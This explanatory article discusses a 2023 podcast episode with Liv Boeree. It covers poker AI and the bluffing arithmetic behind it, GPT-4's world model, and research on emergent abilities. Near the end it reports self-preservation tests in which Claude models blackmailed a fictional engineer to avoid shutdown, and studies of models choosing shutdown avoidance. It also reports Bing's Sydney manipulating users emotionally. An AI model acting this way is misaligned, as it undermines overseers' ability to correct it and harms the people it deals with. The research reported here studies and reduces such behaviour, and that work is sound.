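# Liv Boeree on Poker, GPT-4 and the Future of AI: the 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast episode

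## The episode and its setting

Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Poker, GPT-4, and the Future of AI* (2023) is a podcast episode in which host Gus Docker interviews Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who now makes films and gives talks about global catastrophic risk. The institute published it on 23 March 2023, nine days after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4, then its most capable AI model.

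Boeree argues that an AI is already the best player of no-limit hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Players' private cards were not a lasting obstacle, she says, because poker is a mathematical game that a computer can work out. She thinks GPT-4 must contain some model of the world, even if it is an alien one, and that even the top researchers do not understand what happens inside it. She worries that such systems learn about people from internet text, which she considers a hostile and distorted sample. She also says please and thank you to these systems in case they can feel anything. In her view, the AI companies are in an arms race and keep the rewards while leaving the risks to everybody else. She finds it plausible that this is the most important century in history. Near the end, she says that raw intelligence will probably not be enough and that people should try to build what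 she calls artificial general wisdom.

The episode moves quickly past some of its technical vocabulary. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes large language models as deep artificial neural networks trained on a large amount of data to generate text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct piece more likely. Repeating this over a vast body of writing produces a model that can continue almost any text, including a question that needs an answer. The model is only one part of a chatbot such as ChatGPT. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "AI system" for one or more models joined to other parts, such as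 a user interface or content filters.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend, though current work tends to concentrate on behaviour, according to the Singapore document. One widely used method, which Docker brings up in the episode, is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers sample several answers to the same prompt and have people compare them. They then train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers well.

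### The speakers and the publisher

Boeree writes in *About Me* that she earned a first-class degree in astrophysics at the University of Manchester and then, in 2005, went on a television show that turned out to be a poker boot camp for five contestants. She did not win, but she became a professional player. She won a European Poker Tour championship in San Remo and later a World Series of Poker bracelet, the prize for winning an event at the game's best-known tournament series. In 2014 she and three other players founded Raising for Effective Giving, which asked poker players to donate to charities it judged unusually cost-effective. By her account, it raised more than $12 million, and AI safety was among its causes from early on. She left professional poker in 2019 to work full time on problems such as biosecurity and AI arms races.

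Boeree's films include *Moloch: The Beauty Wars* and *Moloch: The Media Wars*, both listed as further viewing for *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a longer video in a series on game theory and civilisational risk. She also hosts the Win-Win Podcast, about competition and its good and bad effects. She didn't announce the podcast until May 2023, so when she mentions "win-win" to Docker in March, she means the idea, not the show.

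Docker hosts and directs the institute's podcast and has a background in philosophy and computer science from the University of Copenhagen. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that makes grants, runs educational projects and lobbies for policy on powerful technologies, especially AI. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute's open letter dated 22 March, the day before the episode came out, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Boeree does not mention the letter, but some of its language is close to hers, such as its signatories' complaint about an "out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators could understand.

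In the institute's newsletter of 31 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, Akhil (2023) led with the letter and told subscribers that Docker had interviewed Boeree about GPT-4, the AI arms race and the most important century. Akhil mentioned poker only as Boeree's former job, although she and Docker spend about nine minutes on it. So the episode reached many of its listeners as part of a campaign. Docker and Boeree largely agree from the start that the danger is real.

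### Dating the recording

Boeree says that the GPT-4 demonstration was "literally yesterday". Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things*, reported on the demonstration on the afternoon of 14 March, which dates the recording to 15 March, eight days before release. Boeree's other remarks are consistent with that date. She speaks of the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA as having just happened, and she mentions a "previous podcast" with Docker, which the institute released on 16 March.

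Boeree had little experience with GPT-4 at that date. She had watched OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, demonstrate the model and had chatted with it herself for part of a day. The demonstration is best remembered for turning a hand-drawn sketch into a website, but the public could not yet use the image feature. She tells Docker that she has not done "that much interacting" with language models in general and has used the image generator Midjourney more. Her comments are first impressions, much of them based on OpenAI's own demonstration.

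Chatbots were no longer a novelty. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December and probably 100 million monthly users by the end of January, according to ITIF's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years.

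In early February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, and within days testers were posting strange exchanges with it. *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) described several of these. The chatbot insisted to users that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they corrected it. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, it gave its name as Sydney, the developers' code name for the project. It listed destructive acts after Roose asked about its "shadow self", and later declared love for him and told him that he was not happy in his marriage. Microsoft had responded to earlier complaints by saying that this was a preview and that mistakes were to be expected.

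On 14 March, GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4* reported that the new Bing had used GPT-4 all along. Anyone who had tried the preview in the previous five weeks had therefore used an early version of the model, and some of those interactions had gone badly. Boeree mentions in the interview that she knows a couple of people who seem "a little overly attached to Sydney", and she talks about GPT-4 as something a day old. Neither she nor Docker mentions that Sydney, the Bing chatbot, ran on GPT-4. Morris (2023), in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*, reported on 16 March that the waiting list for Bing had shrunk to almost nothing, while OpenAI's own site still offered GPT-4 only to developers and to subscribers paying $20 a month. By the time the episode came out, listeners could try a version of GPT-4 without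 paying.

### Moloch and the companion episode

The "previous podcast" is the Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023). It covers Moloch, the idea behind most of Boeree's work, and moves from beauty filters and scientific citations to new institutions and the acceleration of AI. In the later episode she mentions technologies that are "vulnerable to Moloch" and "Moloch problems" without explaining the word, presumably because she had just explained it in the earlier one.

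In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrificed their children. The modern use of the name comes from Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which is about what he calls multipolar traps. In such a trap, competitors for one thing can each get ahead by giving up something else of value. Those who refuse fall behind, so everyone makes the sacrifice. According to the reader's notes published as *Moloch*, the competitors end up with "the same relative status, but worse absolute status".

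Boeree gave her own version later that year in an interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), where she calls Moloch the god of unhealthy competition. Her most personal example is the beauty filter, software that improves faces in photographs before they are posted on social media. After applying one to a picture she liked, she noticed that she no longer liked the original. But better-looking pictures attract more likes and followers, so anyone trying to build an audience has a reason to use the filter regardless of its effect on their self-image.

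An example with invented numbers shows why this is a trap. Suppose two people compete for followers, and a filter moves two units of attention from the rival to its user but lowers the user's self-esteem by one unit. If neither uses it, both score zero. If only one does, that person scores plus one and the other minus two. If both do, the gains in attention cancel and each scores minus one. Each person is better off using the filter whatever the rival does, since plus one beats zero and minus one beats minus two. So both use it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and Boeree describes Moloch as the same dilemma with many players. Her examples include arms races, river pollution and the race to AGI.

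Boeree does not object to competition itself. She tells Greenberg that the Olympics do the world good, and that a contest is healthy when each player's rewards are aligned with the good of the whole. (She uses "alignment" here for incentives, and elsewhere for AI systems.) Even the Olympics can become unhealthy through doping. She says players fall into a trap more easily when penalties are low, when nobody has the authority to coordinate them, and when they cannot see what the others are doing. To illustrate the last condition, she imagines a runner who gives each of 30 rivals a 5% chance of cheating. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them cheats is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and the runner can easily conclude that the race is already unfair.

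It is less clear, even in Boeree's own account, how much blame the individual players deserve. She tells Greenberg that a Moloch trap needs no malice, only a badly designed game, but adds that it often takes a few self-interested people to start one. *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, her later forum post of a talk on the subject, drew a reply from a researcher in cooperative AI who liked the talk but doubted its call for leaders willing to stop playing the game. The researcher thought willingness alone might achieve nothing, since a company could fire such a leader, and suspected that what matters is how much a leader stands to lose by refusing. If that is right, appeals to conscience will do little until someone changes the payoffs.

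### How the conversation runs

The released episode is 52 minutes long, and the first quarter covers poker and other games. The next thirteen minutes are about GPT-4, the longest stretch on any one subject. Docker then asks how people will treat chatbots, whether the companies are in an arms race, whether this is the most important century, and whether there are problems that more intelligence cannot solve. The last three minutes cover a project that would collect people's accounts of meaningful experiences and train a language model on them.

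Docker often raises objections for Boeree to answer, and usually signals that they aren't Docker's own. Docker introduces a defence of OpenAI with "if I were to take that position", and the question of what could be so dangerous about mere text with "I'm not saying this is my perspective". At other moments Docker does disagree, as when Docker doubts that ordinary people could bring themselves to treat a humanlike chatbot badly and Boeree answers flatly that they will. The episode's machine-made transcript doesn't label the speakers, so readers can mistake an objection raised for the sake of argument for Docker's own view, or for something Boeree said.

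Boeree is well informed and has followed the subject for years, but she is a communicator answering questions as they come. She says that the workings of neural networks are beyond her pay grade, that she can only speculate about the concepts an AI might form, and, after listing her worries about language models, that these are "off the top of my head" and "I'm not an expert". Yet she also says that AGI, if it comes at all, will "definitely" come within our lifetimes, which is a much bigger claim than most of those she hedges. Her dates and figures come from memory and need checking, though some errors would matter more than others. Her argument about hidden information would stand even if she had the size of a poker match wrong, but she would lose one of her main reasons for being so astonished by GPT-4 if it had no model of the world.

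## Poker, hidden information and luck

Boeree's case that a computer can master poker starts from a difference between poker and chess. Both chess players see the whole board, but in no-limit hold'em each player has two private cards, and up to five more lie face up on the table for everyone to use. Players bet in four rounds, with no limit except the chips in front of them. A player wins by showing the best hand at the end or by betting until everyone else folds (gives up the hand). The private cards are hidden information, meaning facts relevant to the game that one player knows and another doesn't.

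A good player usually thinks about the opponent's range, the set of hands the opponent could hold given everything they have done so far, because this is more useful than guessing their exact cards. Boeree tells Docker that players try to narrow down what their opponent may hold while keeping their own range as wide as they can in the opponent's eyes. Bluffing, or betting with a weak hand, helps keep that range wide. A player who bets only with strong cards reveals their strength whenever they bet, and the opponent can fold.

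### Why a computer can bluff

Boeree has noticed that people find it strange that an AI can bluff, because bluffing seems so human. She answers that poker is a mathematical game with Nash equilibria, sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose two players have one round of betting left, with 100 chips in the pot. The bettor, who acts first, holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and can bet 100 chips or check (decline to bet). The caller has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one, and can respond to a bet by calling (matching it) or folding.

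A call risks 100 chips to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If a fraction *b* of the bets are bluffs, a call earns 200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) on average, which simplifies to 300*b* − 100. This is zero when *b* is one third. Folding also earns zero, so the caller has no reason to prefer either. On the other side, a bluff wins 100 if the caller folds and loses 100 if the caller calls. If the caller calls a fraction *c* of the time, a bluff earns 100 − 200*c* on average, which is zero when *c* is one half. Checking a worthless hand earns zero too, so the bettor is also indifferent. (With the unbeatable hand, betting earns 150 on average and checking earns 100, so the bettor always bets.)

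Neither player can now do better by changing strategy alone. If half of the bettor's bets were bluffs, calling would earn 50 on average, so the caller would call every time. If the bettor never bluffed, the caller would always fold, and the strong hands would win nothing beyond the pot. A program can calculate the right amount of bluffing with arithmetic, without any experience of being fooled.

An equilibrium strategy protects a player, but deviating from it can win more against an opponent who makes mistakes, as Boeree says in Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*. If the caller above folded 70% of the time, each bluff would earn 40 chips on average, so the bettor should bluff with every worthless hand, at least until the caller noticed.

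Boeree goes too far when she tells Docker that "it doesn't matter that there's hidden information". Hidden information doesn't stop a computer from playing well, but it makes the calculation much harder. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it, and that the best play in one situation can depend on what the player would have done in situations that never came up. The caller in the example cannot value a call without knowing how often the bettor bets with the other kind of hand. A chess program can search forward from the position on the board without considering situations that never came up.

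Docker also asks about players' faces, which poker programs cannot see. Boeree calls body language "the cherry on top". She says people have played the vast majority of poker hands online, where professionals, like the programs, see only the cards and the bets.

### Skill and sample size

Docker asks whether a weak player can beat much better ones by playing chaotically. Boeree says a novice can get lucky over a very short period, but from about 20 hands onwards the professional "is almost always going to win".

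Poker players usually measure their results in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), the average number of big blinds won every hundred hands. The big blind is the larger forced bet. Let *w* be a player's win rate and *s* the standard deviation, which measures how widely results vary, both per 100 hands. After *n* hands, the player's expected winnings are *w* × *n*/100, but the standard deviation is only *s* × √(*n*/100), because good and bad luck partly cancel. The chance of being ahead is therefore roughly the probability that a standard normal variable is less than (*w*/*s*) × √(*n*/100).

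A reasonable round figure for *s* is 100. The professional Phil Galfond uses 50 for a cautious style of play in *Variance*, and the results of the Libratus match described below imply about 140 for two-player games. Strong professionals win around 5 bb/100, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). A player with that edge is ahead 51% of the time after 20 hands and 94% of the time after 100,000 hands.

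A complete beginner would lose much faster than that. If the professional's edge is 100 bb/100, or one big blind per hand, the professional is still ahead only 67% of the time after 20 hands, but about 99% of the time after 500. The professional would need an edge of about 370 bb/100 to be ahead 95% of the time after 20 hands. In the tests by Provost and colleagues, a program that chose its actions at random lost only 285 bb/100 to one of the strongest poker programs.

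Docker's idea about chaos also has some merit. Wild play loses more on average, but it also makes the swings larger, and the chance of being ahead depends on the ratio of the average loss to the size of the swings. A novice who goes all in on every hand will eventually go broke, but may well be ahead after 20 hands.

These are rough numbers. Card Player's *Variance* objects to such calculations because poker results do not follow a normal distribution and a player's win rate changes with the opponents at the table. Records of real games point to the same conclusion, though. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) analysed a year of online no-limit hold'em, with 456 million observations, each of one player in one hand. In their simulations, skill outweighed chance after about 1,500 hands. They explained in The Conversation that this means a skilled player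 can expect to be ahead of a relatively unskilled one at least three quarters of the time after 1,471 hands, which is still well short of "almost always".

The same data show that luck can obscure skill over six months of play. Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked players who had played at least 1,000 hands by their win rate over six months, then tracked them for the next six. Of the players in the top tenth who kept playing, 13.6% stayed there and 12.3% fell to the bottom tenth. With a measure that allowed for wild play and small samples, 20.7% stayed in the top tenth and 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth.

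Boeree is right that skill wins out over many hands, but 20 is far too few. She gives a better answer later in the episode, when she says a bad player might beat her "pretty often", depending on the sample size.

### Libratus

Boeree says AI overtook people at poker in 2017, when Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals. In January of that year, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days (Boeree remembers "100,000 hands or thereabouts"). They had an incentive to play well because most of their shared $200,000 prize pool depended on their results. Brown and Sandholm report that Libratus beat each of the four individually and won overall by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly three times what a strong professional usually earns. If the two sides had been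 evenly matched, luck would have produced such a result about twice in 10,000 matches.

She says the professionals beat an earlier version "the year before". That program, Claudico, played in 2015. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), the university's own announcement, reported that four professionals finished $732,713 ahead in play money after 80,000 hands and called the result a statistical tie. *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) put the lead at 7,327 big blinds, which is about 9 bb/100. With a standard deviation of 140 bb/100, two evenly matched sides would finish at least that far apart about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Claudico's bets puzzled the professionals. Doug Polk, one of the four, said a person would not bet $19,000 to win a $700 pot.

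Libratus learned to play using a version of counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays simulated hands against itself and keeps a running total, called the regret, for each action at each decision point. It begins by choosing at random. In each hand, it takes one player's side, switching after every hand, and works out what every available action would have earned, including those it would not have chosen (hence "counterfactual"). It then adds to each action's total how much more or less that action would have earned than the average for its current mix of actions. The next time it reaches the same point, it favours the actions with the highest totals.

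The bluffing example shows how this produces a balanced strategy. Suppose the program is the caller and starts by calling half the time.

1. The first opponent is bluffing. Calling would earn 200 and folding nothing, and the program's mix earns 100. The total for calling rises to +100 and the total for folding drops to −100, so the program now always calls.
2. The second opponent has the unbeatable hand. Calling loses 100, which is also the program's average now that it always calls, so the total for calling stays at +100. Folding would have done better by 100, and its total climbs to zero.
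3. The third opponent also has the unbeatable hand, and the total for folding climbs to +100. The totals are equal, and the program goes back to calling half the time.

At equilibrium, one bet in three is a bluff, and at that rate the totals for calling and folding stay level. In the full method, the bettor also learns, and both players' strategies swing back and forth, but their average over many hands moves towards a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player using an equilibrium strategy cannot lose in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

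Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to visit even once. Libratus therefore first solved a simplified game that treated a bet of $101 like one of $100 and sorted the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last round into 1.25 million groups. It used this solution directly only in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it recalculated the rest of the hand in much finer detail. A constraint on the new strategy was designed to stop the opponent from gaining by the change with any cards they were likely to hold. Overnight, Libratus worked out responses to the bet sizes that the professionals had used most. The simplified solution alone roughly tied with the team's previous best program, but with recalculation during play Libratus beat that program by 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands.

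Boeree attributes this kind of success to "a smart enough neural net architecture", but Libratus did not rely on neural networks. DeepStack, a rival program from the same period, used one to estimate the value of positions it had no time to explore. Boeree also says that poker is 10 billion times more complex than Go. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, which is more than the number of decision points in poker, although the two measures are not quite equivalent. Hidden information is a better explanation than size for why computers took longer to master poker than Go.

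### From poker to negotiation

Docker asks whether programs that handle hidden information well could also handle a corporate negotiation, where neither side knows what price the other would accept. Boeree thinks the ability would probably carry over to some extent, at least to simple negotiations that a computer can simulate. She cites as a precedent AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that became the best in the world at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

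DeepMind used the same learning method for each game but trained AlphaZero separately, so the version that had learned chess could not play Go. Brown and Sandholm similarly claim that the techniques behind Libratus are not specific to poker and could apply to negotiation, finance or cybersecurity. Sandholm had hoped for this from the beginning, and during the Claudico match he told Spice and Watts that beating people was only a milestone towards AI that could help them negotiate, for example over a house or a car.

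But someone first has to describe a negotiation to the program. Poker has a complete list of legal moves and an exact payoff for every ending. In a business deal, either side can propose a term that nobody had thought of, and may not know what it is worth. The guarantee against losing also disappears when there are more than two players or both sides can gain.

Docker mentions Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances in private conversation. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes how Meta's program Cicero reached human level at the game in 2022 by combining a language model with strategic planning. Cicero supports Boeree's argument better than AlphaZero does because it had to negotiate in ordinary language, but it was still built around one game with fixed rules.

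### Language models at the poker table

General language models are a different test of transfer because they aren't built for poker. Their training data includes plenty of poker advice, but the same models can also draft a contract. Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, had language models play 5,000 hands each against the company's own program, which plays close to a Nash equilibrium. They adjusted the results for luck, making them as precise as results from a sample about ten times larger. Li and colleagues later tested newer models against the same opponent. The table combines results from both studies.

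| Player | Result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert-written guidance | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | −13.2 |
| Expert-written rules with no language model | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Folding (or checking) every hand | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Random actions | −284.9 |

GPT-4, which astonished Boeree, lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, which came less than three years later, lost almost 90% less than GPT-4. It still made some basic errors, such as misreading its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by mixing up whether they shared a suit.

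Other errors come from ignoring ranges. The models tend to choose the best action for the cards they hold, without accounting for what their bets reveal across all the hands they might have. After an opponent's opening bet, GPT-5.3 raised only with its very best hands, so an alert opponent could have worked out what it held. This barely hurts its benchmark score, because the company's program does not adapt to its opponents. In the bluffing example, a bettor who never bluffs loses nothing against a caller who keeps calling half the time, and does worse only once the caller notices. Against people who adjust, the models could do worse than their results in the table.

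One explanation, which Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) argue for in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, is that poker writing usually explains why one action was right in one hand, whereas an equilibrium specifies how often to take each action across a whole range of possible hands. When they gave language models short rules drawn from a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play, the gap between the models' choices and the solver's shrank by about half.

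Language models also do not reliably act on what they know. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, call this a "knowing–doing" gap, and found that a model played much better when it could consult a solver. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) found something similar in *Instrumenting Failure*, which tested three small models on five simple games. The models' actions matched their stated beliefs about the opponent's hidden position only slightly more often than chance, and one model's actions matched no more often than chance. But the researchers asked for the belief and the action separately, so a model may have acted on a belief it did not state.

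The guidance from Li and colleagues addresses some of these problems. Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, selects the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players, and narrows the choice to a few sensible actions, from which the language model picks one. GPT-5.5 and the rules each lost 13.2 bb/100 on their own but only 5.7 together, so the model was adding some judgement. Both sets of results date from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in either set, and later models may well do better.

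In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science and AI competitions, held a tournament in which eight language models played two-player no-limit hold'em. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) lists Boeree among the expert commentators, along with Polk, who had played against Claudico in 2015.

### Lessons for life

Docker asks whether people exaggerate the life lessons in poker and chess. Boeree, who gave a TED talk on three life lessons from poker, argues that poker resembles life more than chess does because it has both hidden information and luck. She says the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat her almost every time, and she would know why she lost. After a bad run at poker, it is hard to tell whether bad luck or bad decisions were the cause, and she considers this one of the biggest challenges in any kind of decision-making. In her conversation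 with Hear This Idea, she adds that poker teaches people to think in probabilities and to notice when their intuitions are unhelpful.

The sample-size arithmetic supports Boeree's view. A professional with an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands still has about a 6% chance of being behind after 100,000 hands. People choose careers or start companies far fewer times than that, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision was good. It makes more sense to judge the decision by what the person knew at the time.

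That question is easier to answer in poker. *Poker as a Domain of Expertise* (Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues, 2020) describes the game as complex but well defined, with clear rules. The deck has 52 cards, and a player can use a solver to check a doubtful call afterwards. Someone choosing a career doesn't know the odds, may not even know all the options, and has no solver to check the decision with, so "I was just unlucky" is a much more tempting excuse.

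Poker also rewards concealment, because the players compete for a fixed number of chips. A poker player who brings the habit of hiding information to a negotiation may end up with a worse deal, or none. Suppose a seller would accept $300,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to $320,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, but if each bluffs too hard about their limit, there is no sale and together they lose a possible $20,000 gain. Chess also has fixed rules and opposed players, so these differences from life don't undermine Boeree's claim that poker is the closer match.

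## What GPT-4 learned from text, and how to treat it

Boeree is astonished by GPT-4 mostly because of Greg Brockman's demonstration, especially the part where it turned a sketch into a website. Capelouto reported that Brockman photographed a notebook page and GPT-4 wrote the HTML and JavaScript. Boeree remembers a joke website, with a title and jokes to click on. To produce it, the model had to read the handwriting, work out which marks were headings and which were clickable, and write code to match. In the same demonstration, GPT-4 answered a tax question using 16 pages of the US tax code and then rewrote its explanation as a rhyming poem.

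Boeree tells Docker that a system that switches so easily between contexts and concepts must have a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which it uses to produce answers. She adds that this model may be "very alien". She infers how GPT-4 works from what it can do, which is reasonable but not conclusive, since two systems can give the same answer by different means.

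### Prediction and world models

Boeree knows the usual objection that a language model is simply very good at predicting the next word. This is true, but it describes the model's task, not how the model performs it. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers. A model that has to predict the digits after an equals sign could memorise all the sums, but a procedure for adding would take up far less room and would also work on sums that weren't in its training data. Docker makes the same point more generally when he says that developing concepts and a world model may be useful even for a system whose only task is prediction.

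That doesn't show whether a particular model has done so. Stock phrases make a lot of text easy to predict, and the internet is full of code for simple web pages. Examining the model's internals gives better evidence.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin, which it could have done from a memorised link between the two cities. The trace suggested that it also took a longer route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce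 Austin.

To check, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. If it had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have changed the answer to Sacramento.

They also found signs of planning. When the model had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Changing those features at the line break changed the last word of the second line, but changing them at other points had no effect.

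These examples are hand-picked successes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a different, later model than GPT-4. Still, the Dallas experiment clearly shows a next-word predictor using an internal representation of a fact to reach its answer, so "it only predicts the next word" does not refute Boeree's claim. The experiment does not show how complete or coherent such a world model is. GPT-4's knowledge of poker was so patchy that it lost more than it would have by folding every hand.

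The evidence on alien concepts is less clear. Many of the features match ordinary human ideas, such as cities and rhymes, which seems to count against Boeree. But researchers can label only the features they recognise, and their approximation leaves a remainder they cannot interpret, which is where any truly alien concepts would probably be.

### Do abilities arrive in steps?

Boeree says people expected progress to flatten out as models grew, but that the curve has kept rising and may even contain "step functions", with new abilities that nobody can predict. Wei, Tay and colleagues made a similar claim in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. The claim applies to particular abilities, while a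 model's average error in predicting text falls quite smoothly as the model grows.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the models. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and a test counts an answer as correct only if all *L* tokens are right. If the errors are independent, which is only roughly true, the model's expected score is *p* to the power *L*. As *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the expected score on ten-token answers rises from 11% to 60%. At *p* = 0.60 it is only 0.6%, so on a 100-question test the model would more often than not score zero and seem to lack the ability.

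They tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. The apparent jump became a smooth improvement when they counted the wrong digits in each answer. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

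A jump in the score can still matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Boeree makes a related point when she explains why AI mastered pictures before driving. She says a mistake can add to a picture's charm, but a self-driving car must make no more than perhaps one error in billions. Gradual improvement will look sudden wherever people need the whole answer to be right.

Later work has found jumps that better scoring does not remove. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle longer numbers and one that could not, with few in between. The two groups remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of models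 that succeeded rose gradually with size, so an individual model can jump from failure to success even though the probability of success changes smoothly.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when these jumps happen during training. They used ten versions of each of five small models, the largest with 410 million parameters. In one task, the model received a sequence twice, the second time without its last item, and had to supply that item. Some of the smallest models never learned this. The rest learned it abruptly, at different points in training, and the larger ones tended to learn it sooner. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that moves information between parts of a text. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump,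 it could do most of what the model could do after the jump.

Boeree's "step functions" therefore look partly right. Many of the famous examples look sudden because of how they were scored, but some abilities do arrive abruptly, and the timing depends partly on chance. A researcher who trains hundreds of small models can estimate the odds of success at each size, while a company training one enormous model sees only one outcome. Nobody has repeated these experiments at the scale of GPT-4, because training so many large models would cost too much.

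### Hostile text and simple stories

Boeree also worries that models that learn about people from the internet are learning from a distorted sample. When people type to one another, she says, they lose eye contact and tone of voice, and become more aggressive and quicker to assume bad faith. The media make this worse because angry stories attract more clicks.

Docker replies that the models also learn from the best books ever written, and may later learn from films, in which people often behave better than they do in real life. This doesn't reassure Boeree, who says that writers care more about making a story compelling than accurate, and that too many stories divide the world into good and bad people.

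Neither of them gives figures on how hostile the training text is. Developers also train chatbots further on human preferences, so a chatbot does not simply imitate the average of that text. But several experiments have clearly shown that the text affects a chatbot's behaviour.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They gave the models thousands of scenarios with two actions, one tempting but misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary internet text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Leaving the discussion in and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the text, reduced it to 9%. The benefit extended to scenarios that the added documents did not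 cover, and it persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. These are multiple-choice answers, so they measure a model's predictions about how an AI assistant would behave more directly than they measure what the model would do.

Boeree's complaint about stories applies rather literally to AI models. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act, probably because of science fiction it had learned from. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

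To fix this, they trained the model on invented stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories helped even though they were no more realistic than the ones Boeree distrusts.

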